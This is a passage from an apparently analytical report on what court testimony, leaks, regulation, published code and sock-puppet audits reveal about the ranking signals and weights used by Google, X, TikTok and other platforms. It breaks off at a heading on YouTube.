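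The same notes indicate how Google combines signals. It uses over 100 raw signals and groups them into a smaller number of top-level ones. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals:

Top-level signal = a₁ log r₁ + a₂ log r₂ + …

Here each r is a raw signal and each a is its weight. Because of the logarithm, doubling a raw signal adds the same amount whatever its starting value. If r₁ were a count of clicks, a rise from 100 to 200 would help a page as much as a rise from 10,000 to 20,000. A page with few clicks could therefore gain a lot from a small crowd, which would help to explain why Fishkin's tweet worked on a rare search. The notes do not show that Google treats click counts in exactly this way, and they give no values for the weights.

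Hyung-Jin Kim, an engineer who spent years developing Navboost, described three basic signals in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), which Google calls A, B and C for anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks. The notes define the click signal as how long a user stayed on a linked page before returning to the results, which is very close to the dwell time that Illyes had mocked and Splitt had denied using.

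Lehman testified that a "long click", after which a person stays away from the results page for perhaps two minutes, is typically better than a "short click", but that the correlation with relevance is fairly weak. Someone looking for a telephone number may find it at once and return satisfied, while someone who opens a video may stay for five minutes simply because it is a video. Consultants who treated dwell time as a direct measure of satisfaction were right that Google used it, but they probably overestimated its accuracy.

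These notes are weaker evidence than the trial testimony. The engineers were not under oath, and by then Google was fighting proposals to make it share data with competitors. Both engineers argued that rivals could use such data to copy Google's ranking, which helped Google's case. Nayak said that even hundreds of searches and their results would be enough to approximate certain signals. However, neither engineer had an obvious reason to invent a click signal that Google had spent years playing down.

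### A signal in the formula, but not the goal

Google Search does not appear to try to maximize clicks. According to the notes of Nayak's call, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a better experience.

One reason is that people click on the first result partly because it is first, so a system that rewarded raw clicks would keep it there. Nayak recalled that an early signal, which compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it, had this flaw until an engineer corrected for position. *An engine not a camera* (2024), which measured the effect from outside the company, reports that moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50%. The pages were the same in each case, so the difference in raw clicks came from their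 position rather than their quality.

Google's main launch metric, at least until Lehman left, was an information satisfaction (IS) score. An outside vendor pays people to rate search results, and Google computes the score from their ratings. Lehman agreed that most ranking changes in recent years had tried to raise IS, but said that engineers learned not to pursue higher scores in ways that would not help users. Google also runs live experiments. In one kind, it mixes the results of two versions of the ranking into a single list and uses people's clicks to judge which version is better. The live experiments and IS sometimes give conflicting results, and Lehman thought IS was probably the better measure.

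Lehman's slides listed about one million ratings and roughly 100 billion clicks. The government's lawyer suggested that the ratings must therefore be an incomplete measure of quality. Lehman replied that the slides concerned a different use of the data, teaching software about language. A million ratings contain few searches about cats, but billions of clicks include many from people who searched for "cat" and chose a page about a "kitten". Clicks can therefore be training data, a ranking signal or part of an evaluation, and evidence that they are used in one of these ways does not show that they are used in the others.

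Nayak testified the same morning that Google had long preferred ranking functions that engineers wrote by hand, so that they could trace a failure to its cause (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). From 2015 it relied much more on machine learning. In the notes of the February 2025 call, Kim still described almost every signal as hand-crafted, with RankBrain and a later model, DeepRank, as the exceptions. For most signals, hand-crafting meant that engineers fitted a curve to data that included clicks and human ratings, and then set thresholds.

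### The documentation that surfaced in 2024

Between the trial and those calls, Erfan Azimi, a search consultant, found more than 2,500 pages of Google's technical documentation on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The pages had been there from 27 March to 7 May 2024. Gizmodo noted that it was unclear whether someone had leaked them or Google had published them by accident. Azimi took them to Fishkin, who wrote about them in *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (SparkToro, 2024).

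The documentation lists 14,014 attributes, meaning named pieces of data that Google's software can store about pages, searches and users. Some record "good" and "bad" clicks and how long clicks lasted. Two former Google employees told Fishkin that the material looked genuine. Kim's notes from 2025 support their view by acknowledging a leak of Google documents that named components of the ranking system.

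An attribute's name shows that Google had a place to store a kind of data, but not that the live system used it. Fishkin stated that the documentation contains no weights and does not prove which attributes affect ranking, and Kim similarly said that the documents lack the specific curves and thresholds. The click attributes alone would only have suggested that Google ranks with clicks, but they are more persuasive because Nayak and Lehman had already testified that it does.

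Azimi also made claims that went beyond the documents, including that Google built its Chrome browser mainly to collect browsing data. Kim's notes mention a popularity signal that uses Chrome data, which supports the idea that browsing data reaches the ranking system, but not Azimi's claim about why Google built Chrome.

The outside claims about clicks compare with the legal record as follows:

| Outside claim | What the record shows | Result |
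|---|---|---|
| Clicks affect ranking | Nayak and Lehman said so under oath | Confirmed |
| The time before a user returns matters | Kim described it as a basic signal; Lehman called it noisy | Confirmed, strength unknown |
| Clicks count separately by place | Nayak described separate counts by location | Confirmed for 2025 |
| A few hundred clicks can lift a page within hours | No public testimony on how fast Navboost responds | Unconfirmed |
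| Google built Chrome to collect clicks | A popularity signal uses Chrome data | Motive unconfirmed |
| Google's aim is to maximize clicks | Human ratings were the main launch metric | Contradicted |

The weight of clicks remains unknown because no public document gives Navboost's share of a page's final score. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the remedies opinion, in which the judge says that 13 months of Google's user data equals more than 17 years of Bing's. That suggests Google has a large advantage in data, but a large dataset can feed a signal with a small weight. Navboost's share would also differ between a common search with millions of clicks and a rare one with none.

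### Lawsuits over harm to young users

Thousands of families, school districts and US states have sued Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap, alleging that the companies designed their products to keep young people using them compulsively. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs focus on design features such as endless scrolling and notifications. They mention ranking mostly as one cause of long sessions, and the evidence shows more about the companies' goals for time spent than about their ranking formulas.

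Some of the most specific material is still only alleged. Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR were able to read passages the state had tried to redact. According to the complaint, a tool that prompted teenagers to limit their use reduced it only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, and a project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". The state also alleged that TikTok had changed its ranking to show fewer people it considered unattractive. If true, the ranking formula included a term that has little to do with predicting each user's behavior. TikTok responded that the complaint quoted selectively and took old documents out of context. Until a court hears TikTok's side, Kentucky's quotations have the same weakness as selected passages from a leak.

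The Los Angeles trial of early 2026 tested some of Meta's goals in that way. Lawyers for a young woman who said social media had harmed her as a child showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit percentage increases in time spent on Facebook. Zuckerberg testified that the company had once set such goals but had since changed its approach. The emails predate the 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions", when Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected time spent to fall, so they don't conflict with the leaked Facebook documents. A later document listed milestones for Instagram in which average daily use rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called these a way for management to check the company's performance, not goals for staff. Even if the plaintiffs' reading is right, a companywide target for minutes doesn't show whether a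 ranking change had to increase time spent before it could launch.

In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the woman $6 million in total. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Both verdicts concerned the companies' conduct, and neither jury had to decide what a ranking formula maximized. TikTok and Snap settled before the Los Angeles trial began, so it did not test their records against their executives' testimony. YouTube's best-known goal for viewing time was already public. The investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) describes the company's drive, begun in 2012, to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016.

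### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law adopted in 2022, imposes obligations that apply even if no one sues. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that the law defines recommender systems broadly enough to include the ordering of search results. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to public health, elections and children, among other things, and the law lists the design of recommender systems as a source of such risks.

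Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't require numbers, so these disclosures can confirm that a signal exists, and sometimes its direction, but they omit its weight and the experiment that led the company to choose that weight.

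Under Article 37, large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Meßmer and Degeling warned that without clear methods this could become "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to make its existing practices look legitimate. They proposed that auditors start from a specific harm, such as a young adult in a crisis seeing too much material about self-harm, and then choose measurements to test whether it occurs. Such an audit could show that a feed causes harm without identifying the objective behind it. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems at Berkeley, considered audits in cooperation with the platform the most reliable method, but he said in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) that it was unclear what an audit would report even with full access. The annual audits check whether a company meets its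 legal duties, and maximizing viewing time does not in itself breach them.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require a large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system, and approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to the public. The article separately covers data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. The detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, so researchers have had little time to obtain the data and publish results.

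The Commission's early enforcement dealt largely with researchers' access to data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data, a finding the companies can still answer. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access and partly over its blue checkmarks and advertisement archive. The decision against X was final, subject to appeal.

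The Commission came closer to the question of objectives in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. It cited endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the highly personalized recommender system, and said that TikTok had not properly considered warning signs such as how much minors used the app at night. The finding concerns TikTok's effects and its risk assessment. The Commission did not publish the values that TikTok assigns to likes, comments or playtime, which the leaked "Algo 101" document had also left out.

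The Commission has requested more material than it has published. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and a year later it widened its investigation to cover X's move to a system based on Grok, the company's AI model. Researchers may eventually seek similar material. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) note that the law neither lists source code among the data researchers can request nor rules it out. They add that code often depends on settings and data stored elsewhere, and that an outsider who receives it cannot confirm that the company actually runs it.

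## Papers, source code and ranking weights published by platforms

Some platforms have voluntarily described their ranking systems. YouTube's engineers have published conference papers about its recommender. X, formerly Twitter, has gone further, releasing source code and, in 2023 and 2026, the weights in its ranking formula. Outsiders can read a published rule instead of inferring it from its effects, but the company still decides what to leave out and when to update what it has published.

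### YouTube's engineering papers

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Covington, Adams and Sargin describe a model that estimates how long a user will watch a video if YouTube displays it. They trained it on past displays. A display that led to a click counted in proportion to the seconds the user then watched, and a display without a click counted once. With this weighting, the model learns a ratio:

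Learned ratio = total seconds watched ÷ number of displays without a click

Suppose YouTube displays a video 1,000 times, and 50 users click and watch for an average of 240 seconds. Dividing the total watch time by the number of displays without a click gives 12,000 ÷ 950, or 12.6, which is close to the true average of 12 seconds per display. A second video, also displayed 1,000 times, has a misleading thumbnail that draws 100 clicks, but people leave after 30 seconds. Its ratio is 3,000 ÷ 900, or 3.3, so it ranks lower despite having twice as many clicks. The engineers wanted this result because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish.

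The paper clearly describes the prediction target but not the rest of the system. It describes the final ranking only as "generally a simple function" of expected watch time, and the engineers kept adjusting that function through live experiments. Those experiments tracked clicks, watch time and many other measures, but the paper does not specify which measures decided whether a change launched.

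Three years later, Zhao, Hong and colleagues described a newer ranker in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), which predicted signs of satisfaction, such as likes, as well as clicks and watch time. A formula multiplied the predictions together, using weights that engineers set by hand to balance engagement against satisfaction. The paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell from it whether likes barely mattered or often outweighed watch time.

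### Twitter's 2023 code and its separate list of weights

Twitter released much of the code behind its For You feed on 31 March 2023. In a post that Bekavac and Mayer quote, Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, wrote that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The weights were in a separate repository, in a text file accompanying the ranking model. They were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Negative feedback, which combined reactions such as muting and blocking, had a weight of −74, and a report had a weight of −369.

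Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same values for likes, retweets and replies. Solomon Messing, a political scientist who wrote an early commentary on the release, calculated that a reply was worth 27 likes and a reply that the tweet's author engaged with was worth 150, which matches the ratios in the file.

Readers misinterpreted Twitter's code within days. In *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, mjtsai reproduces a claim that each like gave a post a 30-fold boost, each retweet a 20-fold boost and each reply only "1x". Anyone who acted on that claim would have pursued likes over replies, although the ranking formula weighted replies far more heavily. In a commentary for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Messing warned that people had mistaken search parameters for the feed's weights, which probably explains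 these figures. Landian News reports another source of confusion. Twitter's engineers said the weights they first disclosed dated from Jack Dorsey's time at the company, and replaced them with the current ones.

The code also labeled authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk. Fortune (2023) reported that comments beside the labels described them as "used purely for metrics collection" and as a way to avoid changes that hurt one group more than another. Musk said he had not known about them, and Twitter soon deleted the code that counted how often each group's posts appeared. The labels may reveal more about launch metrics than about the possible favoritism in the formula that drew attention to them. Messing noted that if staff considered partisan balance when deciding whether to launch a feature, the counts could affect which safety measures reached users. In that case, the labels could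 influence the feed without being used to score posts.

### The new ranker of 2026

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most AI chatbots, now predicts each reaction from a user's past engagement. X adapted the transformer's design from Grok-1, an earlier language model, and says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The formula is still a weighted sum, but the code did not include the working weights. According to helloai, the weights were still missing in May because X had left out the module that contained them.

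The new design also made bias harder to find by reading the code. Someone who wanted insulting posts to rank higher in an older system could have written a rule, which a reader of the code might find, but a model trained on engagement can learn the same preference without one. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions with emotional and insulting posts, so X's feed could favor them without being instructed to. Readers can't confirm or refute this from the code, because it depends on what the production model learned. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) likewise found that the January release did little to explain how X works.

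On 15 May X added a small trained model and a program for running it, so outsiders could score posts themselves. YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control* compared the model's order with a real feed and found a rank correlation of −0.10, where 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite orders. This is weak evidence that X runs something different, because the test used a miniature model and demonstration weights that counted a reply as half a like, whereas the working weights X published in August counted it as ten likes.

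### The working weights of August 2026

The release of 13 August included the working weights and the code for training the production model, but not the trained model itself. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing (excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) has the most complete list of weights. Antipov gives the same figures wherever the two overlap.

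| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Share by copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback, combined | −74 | Replaced by separate terms |
| "Not interested" | In combined term | −43.2 |
| Mute author | In combined term | −58.8 |
| Block author | In combined term | −31.2 |
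| Report | −369 | −234 |

The effect of the changes is easier to see with two invented posts. Post A is more likely to draw replies and reports, and post B is more likely to draw likes. Using only these three actions, the scores are:

| | Like | Reply | Report | Score in 2023 | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A: probability | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.136 | 0.033 |
| Post B: probability | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.090 | 0.087 |

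Under the 2023 weights, likes add 0.050 to post A's score, replies add 0.270 and reports subtract 0.185. Under the August 2026 weights, likes still add 0.050, but replies add only 0.100 and reports subtract 0.117, so post A, which led in 2023, falls behind post B. The lower reply weight causes this reversal, since the smaller penalty for reports helps A more than B.

The example holds the probabilities fixed, but X replaced the prediction model as well as the weights, and a new model might give the same post different probabilities. Comparing weights from different years therefore shows how the formula changed, but not how much the feed changed.

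*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's guide to the code, describes a bonus of 15 that raised the August reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If both invented posts qualify, A leads again, by 0.333 to 0.117.

Other adjustments follow the sum. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. For repeated posts by one author, Antipov reports a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, which might suggest that the second post keeps half its score. The guide reports that it keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. Both accounts fit the following rule for an author's nth post:

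Multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The formula multiplies each weight by the estimated probability that a particular viewer will take that action. It does not count likes or reports, so people who divided 234 by 0.5 soon after the August release were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A post with a thousand likes can still have a low predicted probability of a like from someone who has no interest in its subject.

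The ratio of 468 applies to predicted probabilities within a single viewer's score. If the predicted probability of a report rises by 0.001, the score falls by 0.234, and the predicted probability of a like would have to rise by 0.468 to offset this. Reports rarely have such a large effect in practice because they are so unlikely. Antipov writes that X added a comment to its code on 14 August to explain that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If the average probability of a like were 0.05, that of a report would be below 0.00005. Likes would then add 0.025 to the score, and reports would subtract less than 0.012.

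The large weights therefore partly compensate for the rarity of the actions. According to another comment in the code, which Foreground Digital cites, the numbers reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. This makes it hard to infer the company's priorities from the weights alone. X might value a copied link more than a like, but not necessarily 40 times as much.

A real report can still affect ranking indirectly, because the model learns from it and may lower its predictions for viewers who behave like the person who reported the post. According to X's comments, this applies only if that person saw the post in the home feed, so a crowd that opens a link from a group chat and reports the post should have less effect on ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that such a campaign could affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

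### Changes since August

The August values soon went out of date. Mick tracked the changes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a series of posts for people who want a larger audience on X. By about the start of December 2026, the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The weight on "not interested" had changed four times, from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes each made the weight exactly 10% more negative, which suggests that someone was adjusting it by hand.

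The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% over this period, but the weight on a like grew by 42%, so the penalty became weaker relative to likes. It equaled 86 likes in August and 79 by December.

Mick also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, the formula stops counting predicted replies to such posts. If the rule is active, X wants some replies more than others, and the weight of 5 is a poor measure of how much it values replies in general. Mick found most of the necessary switches turned on. The last one is not in the public code, but he guesses that it is on too.

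Prediction targets can change as well. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Better predictions could reorder the feed even if every weight stayed the same. Mick found that a new prediction of whether a viewer finishes a video had a weight of zero, so it did not affect the score.

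### A backwards walk through X's code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) carried out the first systematic audit of a major platform's recommender code. They examined the September 2025 update of the repository that Twitter opened in 2023, which contains about 615,000 lines of code. Because reading it from start to finish was impractical, they worked backward from the code that assembles the finished feed. They traced each decision to the component that produced it, checked that the live feed's code could reach that component, and continued until there was nothing further to trace or the path led to code outside the release.

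They sorted components into four tiers:

| Tier | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A formula that puts account reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not necessarily the working values | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| Interface only | A call to an outside service or model | Labels that Grok attaches to posts |
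| Opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts eligible for extra ways into the feed |

The audit found 13 places where running code depended on something missing from the release. The missing parts included the two ranking models, Grok's prompts and the working values of 30 ranking weights. All 30 weights were set to 0.0 in the public code, so the formula as released would have given every post the same score. Readers could see which actions X predicted but not which of them raised a post's score.

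The code X published contained an option, off by default, to multiply the weights by a random factor that varied by user and by day. If X had turned it on, the feed would have had no single set of exact weights for an outsider to find.

Checking which code the live feed could reach prevented other mistakes. Old files still referred to 36 settings that the 2025 release no longer defined, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. These filters no longer ran, but an auditor who hadn't checked could have accused X of using them to suppress its rivals.

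The check also showed that the 2023 boosts for paying subscribers' posts had either disappeared from the 2025 code or become unreachable. The ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input, however, so it could have learned to favor subscribers, disfavor them or ignore them. Bekavac and Mayer propose testing this by scoring matched posts with the status switched on and off, which would require access to the model.

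The audit could give a firmer answer about political labels. Grok could label posts as left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, the label was used only for metrics. The auditors found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used the label in the released code. The code did include an option to record how many posts with each label every user saw. As with the party labels of 2023, the release does not show whether anyone at X used the counts to judge changes to the feed.

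Bekavac and Mayer examined the older repository, not the one that X opened in January 2026, so their count of 13 does not apply to the August release. That release included the kind of working weights they had found missing, but it could have other gaps. They also note that X rarely updated the older code. After first releasing it, X made two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Musk had said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

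### Rebuilding the ranker in a simulation

Published code also lets researchers test changes that the company has not made. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 ranker and simulated how posts from the 2024 US election campaign would spread under different formulas. They classified each post as low or high credibility by the websites it linked to, because usually nobody has judged a new post's claims when the feed first ranks it.

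Their explanation is that the formula adds its predictions together, so enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. Adding the predictions therefore gives low-credibility posts more exposure than a formula that requires some replies or quotes.

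In the simulation, changing the weights did little to narrow the exposure gap between the two groups, and sometimes widened it. Reducing a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotes reached a threshold worked better. This rule shifted exposure away from low-credibility posts without lowering total engagement. Li and Gao found the same pattern in 46 robustness checks.

A simulation like this can isolate one part of a ranker because the posts and simulated users stay the same while the formula changes. This is usually impossible when comparing two real feeds. But the result depends on how well the rebuilt model predicts reactions, and Li and Gao did not have X's trained model or internal logs. They also had to assume that the weights published in 2023 were a reasonable guide to the 2024 feed, which outsiders could not check because X published no newer working values until 2026.

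Their proposed rule also assumes that replies are thoughtful, but people write angry replies too, as Facebook found when it gave comments a high weight. Suppose the rule cut a post's score to a quarter whenever the predicted probability of a reply fell below 0.01. Under the August weights, post B would drop from 0.087 to 0.022 and post A would lead with 0.033, even though A is five times as likely to be reported.

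### Whether X runs the code it publishes

Slashdot readers asked how anyone could know that X used the code it released in August, a doubt that Bekavac and Mayer raise about released code in general. Some rules are easier to test than others. According to Mick, when the For You feed draws on accounts the viewer does not follow, it takes only original posts. If replies from strangers kept appearing there, that would be evidence against X running this version. Their absence would be weaker evidence that X does run it, because a different system could follow the same rule. The weights are much harder to test, because doing so requires the production model's predictions for both the posts a user saw and posts the feed left out.

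X has offered a limited way to compare the published code with the running system. A tool called Under the Hood lets some users download statistics on the labels X has applied to their accounts and posts. Users could check these statistics for contradictions with the published filtering rules. The statistics are totals that do not include the scores of individual posts, so users cannot confirm the ranking weights from them.

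In July 2026 Musk promised to let outside reviewers check whether the running system matched the public code, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. The reviewers would need to inspect the settings as well as the code, because in the system that Bekavac and Mayer studied, X could change the settings while the software was running, and give different values to different groups of users, without changing the code.

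## Automated test accounts

Auditors use sock-puppet accounts to study the ranking system a company actually runs, which may differ from any code it has published. Because software controls the accounts, auditors can change one behavior at a time and see how the feed responds. On TikTok, they have mostly tried to find out which signals shape the feed, while on YouTube they have mostly tested whether recommendations lead people toward extreme videos.

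### How an audit isolates one behavior

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) divides an audit into three steps. Researchers first create accounts and train them by building up a watch history, usually with software that plays a chosen set of videos. They then record what the platform recommends. Finally, they test whether accounts with different histories received different recommendations.

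Comparing accounts is informative only if they differ in a single respect. For *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman ran pairs of accounts in the summer of 2021. Both accounts in a pair ran on the same computer at the same time and scrolled through the same number of posts. The control account did nothing else, while the other also performed the action under test, such as following a creator or liking posts with certain hashtags. Boeker and Urman repeated each test about 20 times.

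Even identical accounts see different posts. TikTok deliberately mixes variety into the feed, and a platform may be trying different versions of its software on different users. To measure this noise, Boeker and Urman ran 11 tests in which two identical accounts only scrolled. On average, between 66% and 70% of the posts differed, depending on the length of the session. If an auditor finds that an account that likes cat videos gets a feed 75% different from the control's, the likes account for only 5 to 9 percentage points of that, and with a single pair of accounts even those could be chance.

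A well-run test shows how a feed responds to an input, but inferring the feed's objective from that response takes further argument. A feed might, for example, rank videos only by the predicted probability of a like. If a test account lingers on dog videos, its history resembles those of people who like dog videos, so the model predicts more likes for dog videos and the feed fills with them. A feed that ranks only by predicted viewing time would fill with dog videos too. The auditor has learned that lingering affects the predictions, but not which prediction determines the ranking. To tell the two feeds apart, the auditor would need videos that rank differently under the two predictions, such as ones that people watch to the end but seldom like. The predictions are hidden, so the auditor would have to guess which videos those are.

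### The Wall Street Journal's TikTok test

In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of TikTok based on more than 100 automated accounts. Each had an invented date of birth, its own IP address and assigned interests such as yoga or forestry. According to *What makes TikTok tick*, the app identified most of these interests in less than two hours.

The best-documented account had the profile of a 24-year-old in Kentucky with an interest in depression. *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022), a master's thesis from the University of Helsinki, describes the software that ran the account, which played videos twice if they had tags such as #sad or #depression and played all others once. After 224 videos and 36 minutes, 93% of what TikTok showed the account was about depression.

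TikTok itself named four signals, which 9to5Mac lists as what people watch, share, like and follow. The Journal concluded that watching mattered most, including rewatching and pausing. In a summary reproduced by IRE (2021), an association of investigative journalists, the newspaper wrote that TikTok "only needs one important piece of information", the time a user lingers on a video. The Kentucky account supports the claim that this information is enough, because the software signaled interest only by replaying videos. It doesn't show whether lingering also outweighs likes, shares and follows, which would require testing those actions too. Aarne points out that the Journal did not publish a detailed description of its experiments or their exact results, so outsiders cannot check that comparison.

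According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, a TikTok spokesperson objected that real people, unlike the bots, have many different interests. A later experiment gives the objection some support. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran accounts with an interest in gaming, in food, or in both. They estimated that once the feed had finished adjusting to an account's interests, food made up about 53% of it for accounts interested only in food, but 18% for accounts also interested in gaming. A person with several interests would therefore probably see far less than 93% of any one subject. Still, mental-health videos may be unusually persistent for real people too. An analysis of nearly 900 users' viewing histories, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), found them harder to get rid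 of than many other kinds.

The objection does not affect the finding that lingering changes the feed. Five months after the investigation, the leaked "TikTok Algo 101" document made it possible to check that finding and see what the accounts had missed.

| Question | Test accounts | Leaked document |
|---|---|---|
| Does watching time affect ranking? | Yes, judging by changes in the feed | Yes, expected playtime is in the equation |
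| How much does it count? | More than other signals, in the Journal's judgment | No values given |
| Which metrics does TikTok try to raise? | Not tested | Retention and time spent |
| What is the ultimate goal? | Not tested | Daily active users |

The Journal correctly identified viewing time as a signal and the direction of its effect. Viewing time also turned out to be a prediction target, but the test could not have established this, because a formula based on likes alone might have produced the same feeds. The reporters also could not have identified the launch metric without knowing which changes TikTok tested and which it kept.

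TikTok's system was meant to retain users as well as maximize watch time, so an interpretation of the result based on watch time alone would have been only partly right. Popular Science reports that, according to the leaked document, TikTok's engineers worried that users who saw only one type of video would get bored and leave, and proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tag. Such a limit would serve no purpose in a system designed only to maximize how long someone watches the next video.

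### Attempts to repeat the TikTok result

Aarne tried to reproduce the Kentucky account in November 2021 and got a very different result. In almost six hours of viewing, TikTok showed the account two videos about depression, the first at around the 700th video. Aarne's other accounts, which ran from Finland with interests such as politics and frisbee golf, also received little or no personalized material.

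Aarne concluded that TikTok had probably changed its system in response to the Journal. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid showing too many similar videos about subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting, and Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm* reports that the company made adjustments while disputing the newspaper's method. But Aarne's replication is weak evidence of a change, because his software gave TikTok very little sign of an interest in depression. It browsed without logging in, since TikTok demanded a US phone number that Aarne did not have, and it had only two relevant videos to replay.

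Boeker and Urman, whose experiments were under way when the Journal published, also could not confirm its ranking of the signals. In their data, following a creator changed the feed most. Watching certain videos for longer came second, only marginally ahead of liking, and their abstract ranks liking above it.

More than three years later, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated many of these tests and found that watching had the strongest effect, which appears to support the Journal. But they also found a serious problem with their comparison. When they used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts, the watch histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that people used only through the website had the same gap. If TikTok's recommender never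 received the likes, the experiment could not show how much a like counts.

Such rankings would be hard to interpret even with perfect records, because the actions have no common unit. Boeker and Urman's software followed one creator in every second session, while in other tests it watched selected videos for between a quarter of their length and four full plays. Following might have a larger effect than watching at some amounts and a smaller effect at others. A result like "following is stronger" therefore applies to the amounts the researchers chose and does not give the ratio of two ranking weights.

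In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) designed a more controlled comparison. Earlier audits had mostly used TikTok's website, although about two-thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues ran the mobile app on simulated phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok about each video watched. They then resent those messages under the names of new accounts, which gave several accounts the same viewing history without replaying the videos. To check this method, they compared four cloned accounts with the original. All five received similar amounts of cooking content, and the clones received far more of it than new accounts did.

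The researchers used cloned accounts to test what happens when a user loses interest in a subject. In a first trial, cooking videos filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last group watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so the button more than offset the effect of watching. In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked significantly better than skipping. The effect of skipping often wore off when accounts began watching the subject again. After 200 videos of skipping, the subject made a significant return in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs.

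This is good evidence that "Not Interested" lowers a subject's share of the feed, an effect missing from the leaked equation, which has no term for negative reactions. But the experiment does not show how the button produces this effect within TikTok's system. The button might add a penalty to the score, reduce the predicted viewing time, or remove videos before scoring, and the feed would look much the same in each case.

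### Whether YouTube pushes people toward extreme videos

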